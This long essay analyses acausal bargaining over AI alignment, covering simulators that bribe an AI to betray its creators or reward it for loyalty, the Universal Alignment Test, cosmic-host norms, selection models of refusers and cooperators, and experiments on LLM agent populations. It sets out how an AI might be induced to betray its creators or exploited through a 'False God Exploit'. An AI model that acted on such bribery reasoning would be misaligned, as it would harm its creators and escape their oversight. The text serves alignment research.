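Green and colleagues think that hostile superintelligences may vastly outnumber civilisations that can simulate whole worlds before they can solve alignment. But the hostile simulators may want different things, so the larger group won't necessarily have more influence over a simulated agent. If 1,000 hostile simulators each ask for a different betrayal and ten aligning simulators all ask for loyalty, the agent has ten offers for loyalty and only one for each betrayal. If a few hundred of the hostile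 simulators all want paperclips, however, their combined offers easily exceed those of the aligning simulators.

The group preferred not to rely on disagreement among bribers, so they now require the AI to want full control of a world at least as large as ours appears to be. To make an acceptable offer, a briber has to give up its own universe, so it should lose at least as much as it would gain by taking ours.

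Green and colleagues are less certain of this patch than they would like, partly because one offer can influence every AI that runs the design. Suppose 100 unsimulated worlds run it, all worlds are the same size, and aligning simulators would give ten worlds in return for loyalty. Hostile simulators that wanted paperclips could together promise 11 worlds and gain 100. In this example, the patch makes bribery not worthwhile only if aligning simulators promise at least 100 worlds. Rival bribers might push the winning offer up towards 100 worlds, leaving the winner with almost no net gain, but the creators would still lose their world. It is also unclear whether every universe should count equally. If simpler universes count for more, a briber might value ours above its own.

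Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection. If the design produces a perfectly aligned AI, a superintelligence that wants paperclips can hand its whole universe to that AI and lose nothing, because the AI will serve its new creator and go on making paperclips. The superintelligence can therefore offer the bribe with little sacrifice again.

The group answers that the briber has just watched this design betray its creators, so it should expect its own copy to accept a bribe from one level further up, where the inhabitants probably don't want paperclips. If the design refused bribes, handing over to the copy would be safe, but the original bribe wouldn't have worked. The answer holds even if the briber knows that nobody is simulating it, because the AI ignores that possibility and would still act on offers it imagines from higher levels.

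However, the answer depends on hostile simulators wanting different things. If nearly all of them want paperclips, an AI that accepts paperclip bribes at every level suits them all, and they lose nothing by handing over. Bostrom points out that nobody understands alignment failures well enough to rule out that most such failures, across many civilisations, produce AIs misaligned in the same direction.

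The design also lacks mathematical definitions of "one level up", "control over resources" and an amount of resources greater than a simple estimate of everything we could ever reach. Green and colleagues hope these will be easier to define than human values, but a mistake could make bribery possible again. For example, if "one level up" accidentally covered a powerful AI in a distant galaxy of our own universe, that AI could make offers too, though it would struggle to offer more than everything within our reach. No one knows how to give an AI an exactly specified goal either, which was the main reason AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave for thinking the approach probably wouldn't work. The group now recommends helping with another proposal that seems easier to implement. One member wrote in their chat that "there are so many ways this could go wrong", but still thought the idea was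 probably worth pursuing.

### Humans, octopuses or rocks

The Universal Alignment Test works only if enough simulators care how an AI treats its creators. David Matolcsi questioned assumptions of this kind in the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, which proposes testing how powerful agents treat weaker ones. He asked how an AI would know to be kind to humans rather than to octopuses, or to rocks, since its simulators might be crystal people who care about rocks in other universes. He accepted that the problem affects every such proposal to some extent, including his own plan to reward AIs that spare their predecessors.

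The post's author replied that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since the stars within reach have plenty of room for them. Some weaker agents might want others to suffer, but the author expected evolution to make them rare. Matolcsi agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes, but said there would not be enough if the AI also had to provide for things that are only loosely agents, or for agents that don't exist yet.

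In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tries to avoid the problem by defining benevolence in terms that would suit any species: an AI should not destroy its creators and should respect their values, whatever those are. He argues that simulators are probably testing for this trait. He also considers the objection that far-fetched possibilities cancel out, since for every simulator who rewards an AI for sparing people, another might reward it for killing them. Turchin answers that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a good reason, but it can't undo their extinction. An AI that controlled a galaxy could also give people a millionth of its resources, equal to the energy of about 100,000 stars, and hardly notice the loss. This is a good argument for waiting while an AI is unsure what its simulators want, but it is weaker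 when a simulator rewards only immediate betrayal.

Matolcsi prefers to bargain first with the nearest alternative histories, which makes the guessing easier. These are the branches that split off during the current AI race, which he dates from the release of ChatGPT. Human groups won in some of them and unaligned AIs in others. The winners share nearly all of their past, so an AI among them could work out that any survivors offering rewards would be humans, and that they would care about humans more than rocks. After reaching an agreement, these winners could bargain as a coalition with the winners of histories that split off earlier, then with worlds that differ in other ways, and finally with worlds where logic seems different. Matolcsi says he took much of this from a conversation with Richard Ngo, who has written about coalitions that broaden in a similar way.

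The order matters because agents that can't communicate have to agree on who is taking part before they can agree on terms. Matolcsi wants a first group that most of its members would pick independently. ChatGPT's release is an obvious starting point for people who remember it, but an AI that had taken over its world might prefer an earlier date that brought in partners it liked better. If, as Soares worries, the nearest histories mostly share our fate, the first coalition might contain very few humans with anything to offer.

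### Making an agent ignore the offers

A designer who doesn't want an AI to choose between simulators could try to make it indifferent to all of them. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a method for blocking acausal cooperation. In his example, two AIs can't affect each other. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples, and each can make either one of what it wants or ten of what the other wants. Since they reason identically, each makes ten for the other.

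Armstrong supposes that an event X, which is almost certain to happen, switches Clippy on. He then replaces Clippy's original score p, the number of paperclips, with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where E(p | ¬X) is the number of paperclips to expect if X doesn't happen and Clippy never runs. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so a cooperative Stapley makes ten paperclips either way. If both cooperate, Clippy therefore scores 10 − 10 = 0. If each makes the item it wants, Clippy scores 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's score, both stop cooperating.

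The method subtracts the benefit that an agent would have received anyway, but keeps the benefit of what it does directly. It does not block deals with partners who can check whether the agent exists, and a simulator can always check. Suppose a simulator offers the AI a world for betraying its creators. If X doesn't happen inside the simulation, there is no AI to reward, so the simulator gives nothing. The AI therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1 for accepting, and the method does not reduce its incentive to take the bribe.

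A designer could also block simulators by making the AI's goal count for less in any world that looks simulated, such as one that breaks the known laws of physics. If the AI really is in a simulation, it would then neglect opportunities that matter there and ignore evaluators with good intentions. An AI indifferent to simulated worlds would also have no reason to spare its predecessors for a reward, which is the only motive the Universal Alignment Test offers. Indifference suits designers who can already make an AI serve them and only fear interference.

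The karma tests post suggests that some AIs may be hard for distant agents to bribe even without this change. A distant agent has no reason to reward an AI that never checks whether the agent has kept its promise, and an AI that follows CDT has no motive to check. If people were the first to promise such an AI a reward, they might have no competitors. But the AI would also have to avoid working out which other simulators were likely, because it could then act on a guess about their offers without checking.

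### Norms that many powerful agents would share

An agent could instead look for conduct that most powerful agents would approve of, whatever else they want. Bostrom develops a version of this idea using the "cosmic host", the powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He gives several reasons why its members might agree on norms. Advanced societies might develop similar values, meet and negotiate, or predict one another's choices and adjust their own. One member could also want us to behave well only because a second member is watching us and will treat the first differently depending on what we do. Members in conflict may still favour the same norm, just as two countries at war might both wish that a strong arbitrator would force them to stop.

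If the host is divided, Bostrom recommends that a newcomer support cooperation instead of picking a side. He compares it to a neutral country that sends humanitarian aid, upholds the laws of war and proposes settlements that both sides would prefer to more fighting, while being careful not to make things worse by meddling clumsily. He thinks the host plausibly cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what the AI wants. It helps if the AI is easily satisfied, for example if it prefers a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies.

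By this standard, the AI in the Universal Alignment Test would fit in poorly with other superintelligences. Bostrom points out that if every existing superintelligence wants a high reward for itself, adding another that wants a high reward for itself does little to help the others. An AI that only wants universes for agents like itself has much the same kind of goal.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 forum post, lists the conditions for Bostrom's idea to work. Advanced civilisations have to be rational in some sense we would recognise. At least some have to be able to coordinate at large scale and have stable preferences about distant places. Those preferences have to give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. Each condition depends on those before it, and the post gives reasons to doubt several of them. Some civilisations might hide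 from everyone else, lose interest in expansion, or lie dormant until the universe is cooler and computation takes less energy. Stronger civilisations might also impose rules on weaker ones with almost no effort, which the post calls domination and doesn't count as a norm.

Bostrom recommends humility, but the post points out that humility is little help to someone who doesn't know what the norms are. The post therefore proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative agents in a large universe might have reason to adopt. They should keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, put preventing extreme suffering first, cooperate with others to the extent that their choices are linked, and prefer actions they can reverse. An agent that followed these norms would refuse a bribe to build a paperclip maximiser. But the list comes from a human author, and the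 post warns that human ideas about alien minds may be parochial.

Andrew Critch, who showed that two FairBots can cooperate with limited proof searches, reaches a similar position in *Acausal normalcy*. He thinks that bargaining with distant civilisations one at a time, especially by simulating them, is less efficient than reasoning about which norms many civilisations would support. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time. The reasoning sounds circular, because each civilisation supports a norm partly on the grounds that others would support it after the same reflection. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, which is related to Löb's theorem. If □(□x → x) → x is provable, where □x means "x is provable", then x is provable too. The proof takes only a few lines, so this kind of circular reasoning need not lead to an endless regress.

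His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Boundaries are easy to notice, so anyone thinking about a norm of this kind can expect others to have thought of it too. On a larger scale, the norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Civilisations could also refuse certain trades on principle, and bribes for betraying one's creators are an obvious example. Respecting boundaries would also be inconvenient for evaluators, because they create people without asking them, show them made-up results and, in karma tests, edit their minds.

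One reader asked why civilisations would settle for norms when they could combine all their values into a single goal and pursue it together. Critch replied that combining values makes each participant vulnerable. The civilisations would have to decide whether to add their goals or multiply them, and one might exaggerate its preferences to gain a larger share. So they would first need a norm about when and how to combine values.

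The same reader suggested that most of these distant agents might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. That would make it harder to guess which norms they would all accept, and kindness to one's creators may not be among them. They might still favour boundaries, since each has territory to protect, but the strongest would have the least to fear and so the least reason to accept limits. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

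*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a set of small experiments from 2026, tested whether written principles could make language models defer to a cosmic host. In 30 imagined scenarios, models chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences, and most ranked the host last. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host first in 18% of cases without special instructions, and in 35% when given principles based on a 90% chance that the host exists. The same principles changed Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only three percentage points. Gemini's rate changed more, by 25 points, with a document that left out aliens and simulators and instructed it to choose policies suitable for any similar agent.

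The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's paper. Claude Opus 4.1 argued that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens need entirely different justifications. Simulators can reward us or switch us off, whereas we have only moral or acausal reasons to consider the wishes of aliens out of contact. Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which an attacker takes advantage of an agent's willingness to defer to a cosmic authority. A hostile simulator could easily try this, because it controls everything the agent sees. An agent that wants to respect the host is therefore safer following norms it can work out for itself than obeying a message supposedly from the host.

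## Checking which agents the rule multiplies

Even if civilisations agreed on what to reward, their rule might not leave worlds with the agents they meant to favour. Each successor applies the rule again, and a world given to the wrong kind of agent can stay with that kind. Repeated handovers therefore work like natural selection, making some kinds of agent common whether or not anyone intended it. The earlier Markov chain followed a single world from owner to owner, but we have to follow many worlds at once to see which agents hold them after many rounds.

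### Refusers and conditional cooperators

Suppose that conditional cooperators hold C worlds and refusers hold R. In each round, every conditional cooperator hands its world to a candidate, but with probability e that candidate is really a refuser. Refusers keep their worlds, and each goes extinct with probability r. After one round, the numbers are

C′ = (1 − e)C

R′ = (1 − r)R + eC

If e is smaller than r, the ratio of refusers to conditional cooperators settles at

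R/C = e / (r − e)

When r is 10%, an error rate of 1% leaves one refuser for every nine conditional cooperators, and an error rate of 5% leaves equal numbers. At an error rate of 10% or more, the ratio never settles and refusers take over, because they lose worlds no faster than conditional cooperators do and also gain every world that a conditional cooperator gives away by mistake.

The refusers' share of all occupied worlds slowly settles at e/r. If refusers and conditional cooperators start in equal numbers and the error rate is 1%, there is still about one refuser for every four conditional cooperators after 20 rounds. Geneticists use the same formula, e/r, for a harmful mutation in an organism with one copy of each gene, where new mutations keep adding carriers and selection keeps removing them.

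A low error rate is hard to achieve when most candidates are refusers. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are refusers and ten are conditional cooperators, and the evaluator uses the earlier test, which passes 90% of cooperators and 10% of refusers. Nine candidates of each kind pass, so the error rate e is 50%. To stop refusers from taking over, the test would have to pass conditional cooperators more than 81 times as often as refusers. To limit refusers to one world in ten, it would have to pass cooperators about 890 times as often. If half the candidates were conditional cooperators, the earlier test would give an error rate of 10%, exactly at the threshold.

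Some of the model's simplifications favor the rule. It assumes that conditional cooperators never go extinct. If 4% of them went extinct each round, the error rate would have to stay below 6.25% instead of 10%. The model also leaves the worlds of extinct refusers empty. If other refusers resettled all of those worlds, r would in effect be zero.

The same thing happens if the danger is temporary. Christiano's 10% is the risk of one dangerous step, and a refuser that survives it might be safe from then on. When r is zero, every mistake permanently adds a refuser, and with an error rate of only 1%, refusers control half of all worlds after 69 rounds. Conditional cooperators can limit this by handing over only while their own worlds are in danger.

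The model also omits an effect that favours the rule. If successors test as accurately as their predecessors did, lines that test more accurately last longer. After those 69 rounds, a line that errs 1% of the time holds half of its original worlds, while a line that errs 5% of the time holds about 3%.

### How unconditional cooperators let refusers in

An unconditional cooperator passes any test that checks only whether a candidate hands over the world. Even if conditional cooperators outnumber unconditional ones twenty to one, an evaluator using such a test will pick an unconditional cooperator nearly 5% of the time. The unconditional cooperator then gives the world to whichever candidate it creates. In the table, 90% of those candidates are refusers, the rest are conditional cooperators, and r is still 10%.

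| Conditional cooperator picks a refuser | Conditional cooperator picks an unconditional cooperator | Refusers per conditional cooperator in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.27 |
| 1% | 8% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 11% | Grows without limit |

Picking an unconditional cooperator is almost as bad as picking a refuser, because nine times out of ten a refuser gets the world in the next round.

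Researchers who study reputation have run into the same problem. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) summarises earlier work on people who help those who have helped others. If all helpers check recipients' records and refuse anyone who has seldom helped, they keep out free riders as long as qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the record, b is the benefit of the help and c is its cost. But while everyone is helping, indiscriminate helpers do just as well as those who check. Indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common by chance, and free riders can then return.

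When reputations are either good or bad, eight kinds of norm can keep cooperation stable. All eight tell people to refuse help to anyone with a bad reputation, and all let people in good standing do so without harming their own reputation. The handover rule needs both parts too, because a conditional cooperator has to reject refusers without being mistaken for one. A conditional cooperator is also in a harder position than the helpers, because unconditional cooperators use no resources on testing, which gives them an advantage unless evaluators deliberately look for them.

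### When cooperators mostly meet cooperators

Biologists have long asked how altruism can spread when it leaves the altruist worse off. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that the right mathematics comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory (EDT). His later paper *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002) uses Jeffrey's mathematics to derive a well-known biological result.

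Suppose that cooperating costs an agent something and gives its partner a benefit. If agents meet at random, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often, so defectors do better by exactly the cost. Now let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner does. Cooperators do better when

(p_C − p_D) × benefit > cost

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, so the difference between how often cooperators and defectors meet cooperators has to exceed one third. If cooperators meet cooperators 60% of the time and defectors meet them 20% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 points and defectors 1.6.

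Hamilton's rule applies regardless of why cooperators meet each other. Hamilton mentioned that they might be relatives, recognise fellow altruists, or carry a gene that also draws them to the same habitat. In a handover, they meet because evaluators test candidates. A civilisation with even odds of being inside a simulation has a causal reason to cooperate when (a − f)V > c, where a and f are its chances of release if it cooperates and if it doesn't. This is Hamilton's rule with release as the benefit.

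The link with EDT is just as close. An EDT agent playing against an inexact copy of itself cooperates if their choices match more than two thirds of the time. At exactly two thirds, the chance of meeting cooperation is two in three for a cooperator and one in three for a defector, so the difference is one third, as in Hamilton's rule.

Selection could also produce cooperation by shaping what agents want. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that when like tends to meet like, selection favours partly Kantian preferences. An agent with such preferences gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, and the remaining weight to its own payoff. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates if κ is more than one third. Selection favours a κ that matches how strongly like meets like, so the condition for cooperation is the same. An agent with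 these preferences can cooperate while following causal decision theory (CDT), because it doesn't need to treat its own choice as evidence about anyone else's.

EDT and natural selection can still favour different behaviour. In the earlier chewing-gum example, EDT apparently advises against chewing because most chewers carry a dangerous gene. But suppose there are four types of people, with or without the gene and with or without the habit, and children are always the same type as their parents. Chewers without the gene die least often, so they eventually take over the population. Selection therefore favours chewing because it helps people survive, even though it is at first evidence of carrying the gene.

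*Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* also questions the parallel, but on different grounds. Biologists can calculate how altruism evolves in two mathematically equivalent ways. *Inclusive fitness* credits an individual with its effects on others, while *direct fitness* counts the individual's own expected offspring. The paper argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes clearly, and that its structure resembles that of CDT. The same evolutionary facts can therefore be described causally or evidentially, so the success of cooperators doesn't show which theory of rational choice is right.

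Hamilton's idea is also easy to misapply. A common shortcut adds a fraction of the partner's payoff to one's own. Skyrms tests it on clones that get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 1. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation should win. But if each clone adds its partner's whole payoff to its own, mutual cooperation scores 6 and a lone defector scores 8, which wrongly suggests that defectors would persist. The shortcut fails because it counts the partner's whole payoff instead of the difference that cooperation makes. A civilisation that counts the golden rule both as one of its values and as a policy risks a similar error.

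Hamilton's rule has this simple form only if costs and benefits are additive. Okasha and Martens point out in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original theory assumed this. Costs and benefits in a handover aren't additive if, for example, a second world is worth less to a civilisation than its first.

### Whether selection would produce superrational agents

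A single game can't settle the dispute over superrationality, because if an agent cooperates with its copy and does well, a defender of CDT will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway. But selection depends on how well agents do, regardless of who is right about why. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines a planet where near copies of agents regularly appear and play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, and where successful agents get more copies. Superrational agents there cooperate with their near copies and defect against everyone else, so they multiply faster than followers of CDT, who always defect.

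With the payoffs used here, agents paired with near copies of themselves get 3 if they are superrational and 1 if they follow CDT. If the number of copies is proportional to the payoff, a superrational line that starts as one agent in a million will be the majority after 13 generations.

Earth is a little like this planet, because children resemble their parents and our ancestors often faced dilemmas of this kind. Yet Oesterheld thinks superrationality has not evolved strongly in people. One reason is that most human dealings are repeated, so people can cooperate by rewarding and punishing each other. Another is that evolution can hard-wire creatures to cooperate with those that closely resemble them. On the imagined planet, a creature that cooperated in this way without thinking would do just as well as a superrational one.

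Evidence about how people reason is mixed. Oesterheld describes an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which people defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% of the time when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% of the time when they didn't know. One would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence about a choice they haven't yet seen, though the usual explanation is irrationality. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life.

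He also notes that evolution across a multiverse would favour creatures that help similar minds elsewhere, but he suspects that almost no creatures with human abilities or less can do so. Civilisations that create candidates and give them worlds could help such minds, so selection might favour superrationality more strongly among them than it has among us. But selection could equally favour civilisations that hand over worlds out of habit or for their own advantage. Being selected for cooperation is also not obviously a reason to cooperate.

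### Artificial agents that look for their own kind

Agents can recognise agents similar to themselves with little information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) studies pairs of agents that see only a rough measure of how different they are. In one example, each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference does not exceed it. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1.

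If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.9 cooperates 20 percentage points less often and gains 0.2 points from this in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. But the two agents now look less alike, so the other cooperates 10 percentage points less often, and the first agent loses 0.3 points as a result. So neither agent gains by changing its threshold. Constant defection is also stable, as are lower shared thresholds that lead to partial cooperation.

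Learning agents reach different outcomes depending on how they start. When the researchers began with random agents and trained each in turn to do as well as possible against the other, the pair generally ended up defecting. The pair reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained the agents to cooperate with copies of themselves and exploit random opponents. Civilisations that begin with no inclination to cooperate with their own kind might likewise never reach cooperation.

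Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), built an agent that has to infer which others are like it. Earlier models of how cooperative preferences evolve either made everyone's preferences visible or, like Alger and Weibull's, relied on agents with similar preferences tending to meet. The new agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, values its own payoff in full and weights each other player's payoff by the probability that the player values payoffs in the same way. This rule is a graded form of conditional cooperation, and it refers to itself. Each player tracks only what an outsider would conclude from the events that both players saw, which avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs.

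The researchers put Bayesian Reciprocators in a population of ten with selfish players and altruists who value everyone equally. No two games had the same payoffs. At each step, a random player copied another player's type, usually that of a successful player, or occasionally switched to a random type. Selfish players won if each pair met only once or twice. With three or more meetings, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine meetings, they stayed ahead of selfish players as long as players took unintended actions less than 30% of the time.

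A handover happens only once, so the version in which pairs never meet twice is more relevant. Bayesian Reciprocators can still win in that version if players can watch one another's games. They coped even when more than 20% of actions were unintended, but selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Observation errors do more harm because players end up with different beliefs about who is cooperative, while each assumes the others saw the same thing.

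Altruists were also harder to identify than selfish players, since they and the Bayesian Reciprocators both start out cooperating. Players identified altruists faster when they could watch them help players already known to be selfish. An evaluator can run a similar test by showing a candidate made-up evidence that its own candidate is a refuser. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no one can behave like the Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting its values. That may be true in their games, but none of the rival strategies cooperated until one decisive move and then defected, as a refuser can after release.

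### Generations of language models

Some experiments apply selection directly to populations of language models. Vallinder and Hughes gave 12 agents 10 units each and had them play 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what its partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The richest half then survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models from 2024.

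Generosity increased only among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, and only in three of the five runs. The first generation in those three runs gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is too low, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Claude's gains shrank when donors could see only one step back, which suggests that it helps to know whom a partner has been generous to. Letting agents spend units to punish others helped Claude somewhat but made Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, because they punished in 14% of encounters.

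The experiment couldn't fully separate selection from a tendency of new Claude agents to be more generous than the survivors they learned from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. In that paper's experiment, 20 Claude agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and altered copies of successful agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In a control group where agents were removed at random, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but a study without a control group could easily mistake a similar change for the effect of selection.

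Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These then competed in populations of 12 until one attitude took over. With equal numbers at the start and no errors, cooperation was the most common winner in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With eight aggressive agents at the start and a 10% chance of reversing each action, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time. Aggression would have won about 67% of the time by chance alone from that start, so errors had removed most of the advantage that selection gave to cooperators.

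Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies came to dominate groups of 64 in all three games studied, while groups of four stayed more cooperative in two of them. *CoopEval* (2026) found that when games included mechanisms designed to support cooperation, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. A handover rule is such a mechanism if the tests behind it are accurate enough. The type of game can also change which agents win. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, where agents submitted programs that others could read, cooperative agents did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents that simply maximised their own payoff dominated a more complicated coin-collecting game.

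Selection can also change traits that nobody is trying to select. In one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents had to pay for each unit of text they wrote but lost nothing for wrong answers. They came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents didn't know the payment rule, so none of them could have planned this. Evaluators could cause a similar change if they favoured candidates whose decisions took little computation to predict. Rigid societies are probably easier to predict than thoughtful ones, so such evaluators might fill their worlds with successors that cooperate reliably but do little else well.

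## Deciding whether to act as one's selector wanted

Suppose a civilisation learns that it exists only because an evaluator selected for agents that hand over. That selection explains why the civilisation is inclined to hand over, but it isn't obviously a reason to do so. HonoreDB (2011) raised the same question about human beings in *You're in Newcomb's Box*.

### Prometheus and Azathoth

In the first part of HonoreDB's puzzle, a trustworthy being called Omega shows someone two boxes, each containing $100. The person may take both or only Box B. Omega says that a god called Prometheus looked through many blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take only Box B in this situation. His predictions were very good but not perfect. Taking both boxes pays $100 more, so the only reason to take one is that Prometheus seldom created people who would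 take both.

The second part of the post replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which HonoreDB calls Azathoth. People exist because their ancestors had children. If it is right to take one box from Prometheus, it seems equally right to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating, rape or murder. HonoreDB doesn't want anyone to accept this conclusion and asks readers to refute it. Until someone does, HonoreDB suggests weighing a lower chance of having existed against everything else one values.

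Some people seriously make milder versions of the argument. *Philosophical Parenthood*, another forum post, argues that intelligent people have a reason to have children. When a reader asked why this should matter to someone whose own intelligence is already fixed, the author referred them to updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Knowing that one exists

Many readers replied that anyone standing in front of the boxes already exists, so taking both would show only that Prometheus had made a mistake. Prometheus makes two-boxers rare, but one of these readers, Aris Katsaris, pointed out that those who exist get $200, while one-boxers get $100.

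The same reasoning applies to *transparent Newcomb*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that sees two full boxes can take both and get $1,001,000, and causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend this. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also defends taking both boxes, though he grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million and most who take both get $1,000.

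A follower of UDT compares policies instead. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box whenever both are full earns $990,010 on average, and always taking both earns $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million. Katsaris eventually accepted this but doubted that a human could do it. So followers of CDT and EDT can reasonably reply that they already exist, but a follower of UDT needs a different reply.

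Prometheus differs from this predictor because someone whom the predictor expects to take both boxes still gets to choose, with an empty box in view, while someone whom Prometheus rejects never exists to make a choice. A follower of UDT therefore has to decide what its absence from a world is worth. Suppose Prometheus is right 95% of the time, existing is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and never existing is worth nothing. A policy of taking one box is then worth about $950,000, and a policy of taking both about $50,000. An agent that averaged only over the people who exist would compare $100 for one box with $200 for both, and take both. As one reader put it, total utilitarians want to take one box from Prometheus and average utilitarians want to take two. If Prometheus would have created someone equally happy in the agent's place, an impartial agent has no reason to care which of them he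 chose.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that existence is a special case. An agent that considers counterfactual mugging before the coin toss expects to gain by committing to pay. But an agent can't commit to anything before it exists, and once it exists it can only lose by honouring a deal about whether to create it. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which is always too late. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes updateless choices as something like cooperating with one's past self, but an agent has no past self from before its creation.

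This argument should persuade anyone whose reason for accepting UDT is that advance commitments are beneficial, but not someone who thinks the advance standpoint is right in itself, since they can imagine taking it before they existed. Armstrong also allows an exception for agents that care about worlds that don't contain them, in which case the deal is ordinary acausal cooperation. Another exception is for agents that are unsure whether they are simulations their creator is using to decide.

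Prometheus could well predict people by simulating them. Let p be the agent's probability that it is in such a simulation, and let V be what it would give for Prometheus to create the real person. Under CDT, taking one box is then better when

pV > 100(1 − p)

If the agent is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box is worthwhile as long as the agent values the real person's existence at more than $100. Katsaris agreed that the puzzle made sense on this reading, but placed no value on being created in another world and would still have taken both boxes. Natural selection doesn't simulate anyone, so this argument gives nobody a reason to obey Azathoth.

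### Selection by prediction and selection by past success

Prometheus looks at each blueprint and predicts what that particular person will do. Natural selection involves no such prediction. People inherit genes that helped their ancestors reproduce, and having no children doesn't make a person any less likely to have been born.

HonoreDB answered that a predictor could be the product of an evolutionary process. Omega might have trained the predictor on copies of every human mind that ever existed, in chronological order, so that it acted like a predictor without knowing it was one. Or Omega might make no predictions and instead fill the box if the past player who most resembled the agent took one box. HonoreDB thought that neither change should alter the answer if the prize was large enough to offset a less reliable match.

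One reader tested this with a worked example. It uses the prizes from the ordinary Newcomb's problem, $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the match is always 95%.

| What determines whether the box is full | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction that is right 95% of the time | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| The choice of a similar person, who agrees with the agent 95% of the time | $950,000 | $51,000 |
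| The choice of a parent, who had the agent only because the parent took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The reader gave $50,950 for taking both boxes in the first case. This leaves out the extra $1,000 that a two-boxer also collects when the predictor is wrong. The correct sum is

0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000

which doesn't affect the conclusion. The first two rows are identical, so HonoreDB was right that copying past behaviour can work just as well as predicting. The last row is different because the agent's existence reveals what the parent did. The box is certainly full, and the 5% of children who depart from their parents' example get an extra $1,000.

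HonoreDB replied that the same logic would have people take both boxes in every version of transparent Newcomb. That is correct, so the last row is again decisive only for followers of CDT and EDT. A follower of UDT sets aside its knowledge of what the parent did and asks whether its policy covers the parent's choice as well as its own. The answer depends on why it and the parent agree 95% of the time. One policy governs both choices if both work through the same reasoning, but not if they merely share a temperament.

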